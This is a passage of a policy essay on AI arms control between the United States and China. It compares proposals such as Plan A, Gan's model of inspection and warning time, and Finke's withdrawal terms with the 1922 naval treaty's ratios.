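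Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, of which the plan estimates they could find 98.5 percent. Each government moves its chips to data centres that the other can audit. The same ceiling on AI capability applies to both countries, and they raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on safety.

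Plan A sets an equal ceiling on capability. Alexander thinks China would accept this because it is losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

The plan includes a fixed ratio, but only as a fallback. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains how it would work. The United States and China keep building compute during the deal, which would make a later race faster and more dangerous. The United States therefore puts its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own exposed data centres before the other can seize them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each country might also hold a kill switch for the other's machines. Both would then fall back on protected "cold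 storage" stocks of chips, in some ratio reflecting the balance of power before the deal.

This again uses existing strength as the basis, so negotiators would face the same arguments about the unit and the date of the count. If China had caught up by then, a collapse of the deal would return it to roughly a tenth of American compute. China would therefore have a strong reason to keep the deal, and the United States would have a reason to end it.

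The co-author cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 percent, and gives a well-executed ten-year version a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20 percent if there is no slowdown. But "well-executed" presumably excludes most of the breakdowns, so the comparison makes the plan look better than it is. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the stockpiled compute matters most to people who are only moderately worried about AI. If the danger without a deal is 10 percent, a failed deal followed by a much faster race could leave the world worse off than no deal.

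### Terms that suit one side

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A in *AI 2040* assumes away the hard part. He argues that Beijing would want access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that Washington would refuse to grant them. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. According to him, *AI 2040* itself gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

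His objection is right if both governments care mostly about relative power, because then g is small and any gain for one is a loss for the other. It is weaker if they fear the AI itself. He shows that each of the obvious terms offends somebody, but not that no acceptable terms exist. The obvious terms at Washington also offended somebody, and a deal became acceptable once Katō Tomosaburō asked for a freeze on bases.

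*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, doubts that China will feel it needs a deal. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, from batteries and electricity to industrial robots. A confident, rising power may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. On this view, f, as used above, is high.

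One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would be keener on a deal, since the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one. This is probably true, but it partly supports Friedman's point, because whatever makes one government keener on a deal makes the other more reluctant, unless it is a danger that frightens both.

The same critic also objects, more practically, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way to make models learn on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators think the method is safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic asks why a country would make its economy vulnerable to its rival when the two have no way to resolve a disagreement short of mutual destruction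 except shouting. The author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better one if someone proposed it.

The naval treaty had no court either, but its tonnage limits left little to interpret. Even so, the governments spent more than a month on the meaning of "Japan proper". A limit on AI capability would need a new judgement with every new technique, so the critic's complaint is serious. A ratio of compute would at least produce fewer of these disputes.

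### Gan's model of warning time

If one country secretly breaks the limits, the other needs time to notice and respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long this takes when both countries have paused work on stronger AI.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader halts while the follower carries on, the gap shrinks according to

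dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from G₀, it reaches zero after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

Copying lets the follower catch up quickly while the gap is wide, but it helps less as the gap narrows, so the follower then relies on its own slow research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project and worked back from them to conclude that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's early progress.

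Compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster and closes the same capability gap sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

The third step asks whether a government would cheat. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat that the other side catches in time gets only the race. If inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other side has w months in which an answer would still help, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

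mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

Inspectors therefore have to catch only 32 percent of cheats to make cheating unattractive.

Finally, each country has to pay for inspectors, and monitoring at a rate of m detections a month costs each of them 27m. Each gains 1.5 from co-operating instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than m = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 detections a month. With that much monitoring, the agreement needs a warning time of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. Catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring the agreement needs would cost each country more than it gains from co-operating.

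The date when co-operation ends depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends co-operation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, co-operation ends at month 25.5. It ends at month 12.4 if the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader shrinks as well. Gan otherwise fixes that time at 12 months.

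Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control in these payoffs. In the main example, a follower that cheats and overtakes the leader still loses the race, because the leader restarts and finishes first, so the result depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. A government might also not be satisfied with a deterrent that lets 68 percent of attempts succeed. I would put no weight on month 18.9 as a forecast, but the explanation of why the warning time shrinks is convincing.

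### What inequality does to the warning

The warning is shorter when the two countries are more alike. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and copies nothing, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 divided by 4.4). The agreement needs 6.9 months, so the two countries could not begin one unless monitoring became much cheaper.

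Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing also gives a rough test of particular ratios. If the treaty freezes total compute as well as the ratio, the follower's research no longer speeds up. On Gan's other assumptions, the follower then needs 5.07√r months to close a six-month gap, where r is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The table gives the warning time in months.

| Leader's compute to follower's | Compute growing, start of pause | Compute growing, after two years | Compute frozen, any date |
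|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 16.0 |
| 5:3 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 1:1 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

A ceiling on total compute stops Gan's clock, at least until better algorithms restart it. With compute frozen, a 10:1 ratio gives far more warning than the 6.9 months required, while 5:3 gives slightly less. Plan A instead deliberately adds compute. It also makes research public, which helps a covert project. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that such a project could use 38 percent of all progress under full transparency, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy.

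But this warning protects the leader. A follower with a tenth of the compute has to trust the leader not to use the other nine-tenths to build a lead the follower can't close. Nagano objected to the naval ratio for the same reason.

Inequality can also shorten an agreement in Gan's model. In the main example, each country expects half of the control if they race. If the follower expects only 45 percent, it gains less from co-operating and is more tempted to break out, so the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 40 percent it moves to month 2.9. Unequal compute by itself lengthens an agreement, but a country with much less compute will probably also expect less control from a race, which shortens it.

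The model does not account for wounded pride, which did much to turn Japan against the naval treaty. Leaving the ratio out of an AI agreement's text would not help much. The naval treaty listed only tonnages, and people still knew it as 5:5:3.

### Leaving the agreement

Finke proposes a five-year limit on the compute used to train a model. An organisation set up at the start would then specify when development could safely go further. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

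He bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the signatories and begins to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories need to be free of the agreement by the time the newcomer finishes. Of 86 international agreements that other researchers examined, 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less.

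| | Naval treaty (Article XXIII) | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First term | To 31 December 1936, more than 13 years after entry into force | Five years |
| Notice | Two years | Four months |
| Reason required | None | Extraordinary circumstances |
| Time to build | About three years for a battleship | Four to twelve months for a data centre |
| Warning if a country waits before building | About five years | Eight to sixteen months |

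The two notice periods are not very different as a share of construction time. But a government can prepare before it gives notice, as Japan did with the Yamato class. An AI power could likewise collect chips and prepare sites while staying within a limit on training.

The five-year term is harder to reconcile with Gan's results. Finke's limit applies to training, so countries could go on accumulating chips, and none of Gan's main examples lasts much beyond month 31. The agreement would have to limit total compute too, or monitoring would have to become much cheaper during the term. Finke himself also says that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal would spend the last months preparing to race.

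Requiring a reason for withdrawal would probably not stop a country that was determined to leave. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. Japan could easily have cited extraordinary circumstances to justify giving notice in 1934.

### Compensation, review and a moving ratio

Katō Tomosaburō accepted a 60 percent ratio partly because Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific, which mattered more to Japan than to Congress. An AI agreement would need a similar trade. Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls, which China wants badly, though any extra chips would have to fit under the agreement's ceiling. Tariffs are another possibility, and the US and China already discuss AI in their trade talks.

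Gan's formulas give some idea of how much compensation might achieve. With a follower that expects 40 percent of control, the agreement needs 11.2 months of warning. If the leader pays the follower the equivalent of a tenth of the value of control, and stops paying if anyone cheats, the agreement needs only about 7.0 months, almost as little as with equal prospects. However, the payment has to be something the leader can withdraw, and a follower that remembers past sanctions may not value it highly.

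Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada resemble Article XIX in using geography to make an attack less attractive. Article XIX seems safer, because it kept bases away from the rival's home waters, while Plan A puts each country's most valuable machines within the rival's reach. Friedman warns that this placement invites seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction in a false alarm.

A scheduled review would carry over to an AI agreement more easily, but it would have to happen more often. The naval treaty provided for a technical conference after eight years. In Gan's main example, the warning time shrinks by almost two months in the first six months, so an AI agreement would need a review at least once a year. Governments would also be tempted to build up before each review, as the Japanese navy planned to do after 1922. One answer is to keep the old limits in force unless both countries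 agree to change them, which was the rule under the naval treaty.

A ratio that changes over time may be the most promising option. The naval treaty's replacement schedule worked this way for Britain, which gave up first place gradually. An AI agreement could hold the leader at 10 units of compute and let the follower grow from 1 to 6 over ten years, or about 20 percent a year. The ratio would end at 5:3 without the leader destroying anything, and the follower could tell its public when the gap would narrow.

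But under the frozen-compute formula, the leader's warning time would fall from 16 months to 6.5, dropping below the required 6.9 in the tenth year. Each increase for the follower would therefore have to wait for better monitoring. The leader might also refuse a later step once it had a new president. When a ratio is scheduled to move against a country, the country knows the date by which to leave. Japan's share of heavy cruisers was due to shrink in stages under the London treaty, and Japan left before the last American ships were due.

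### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to the terms. They think China favours limits because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down. They also argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they would weapons, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They think the United States should instead develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent.

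The worry about unequal enforcement is reasonable, and Japan's overweight cruisers are a small example of it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that a covert Chinese project would not need to win for the deal to be worthwhile to Beijing, because slowing America might be enough. But the argument about legal briefs applies to limits on how AI is used, and a compute ratio would not require inspectors to know what a model was writing.

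Dodge and Hochberg's evidence against a treaty also weakens the case for the export controls they prefer. They describe smuggled servers and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but these are also ways around export controls. A treaty would at least put inspectors inside Chinese data centres. They also cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the United States could probably get a better ratio now than later, provided it wanted one.

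### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor China has proposed a ratio for AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

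When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

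On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week and again in Miami. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists these as their third and fourth meetings of the year. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

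Friedman recommends these modest steps as a beginning. The governments went from first soundings in 1921 to a signed treaty in about seven months, but they all already wanted to stop building. Trump's remark in September suggests that the leader in AI does not yet want to stop.
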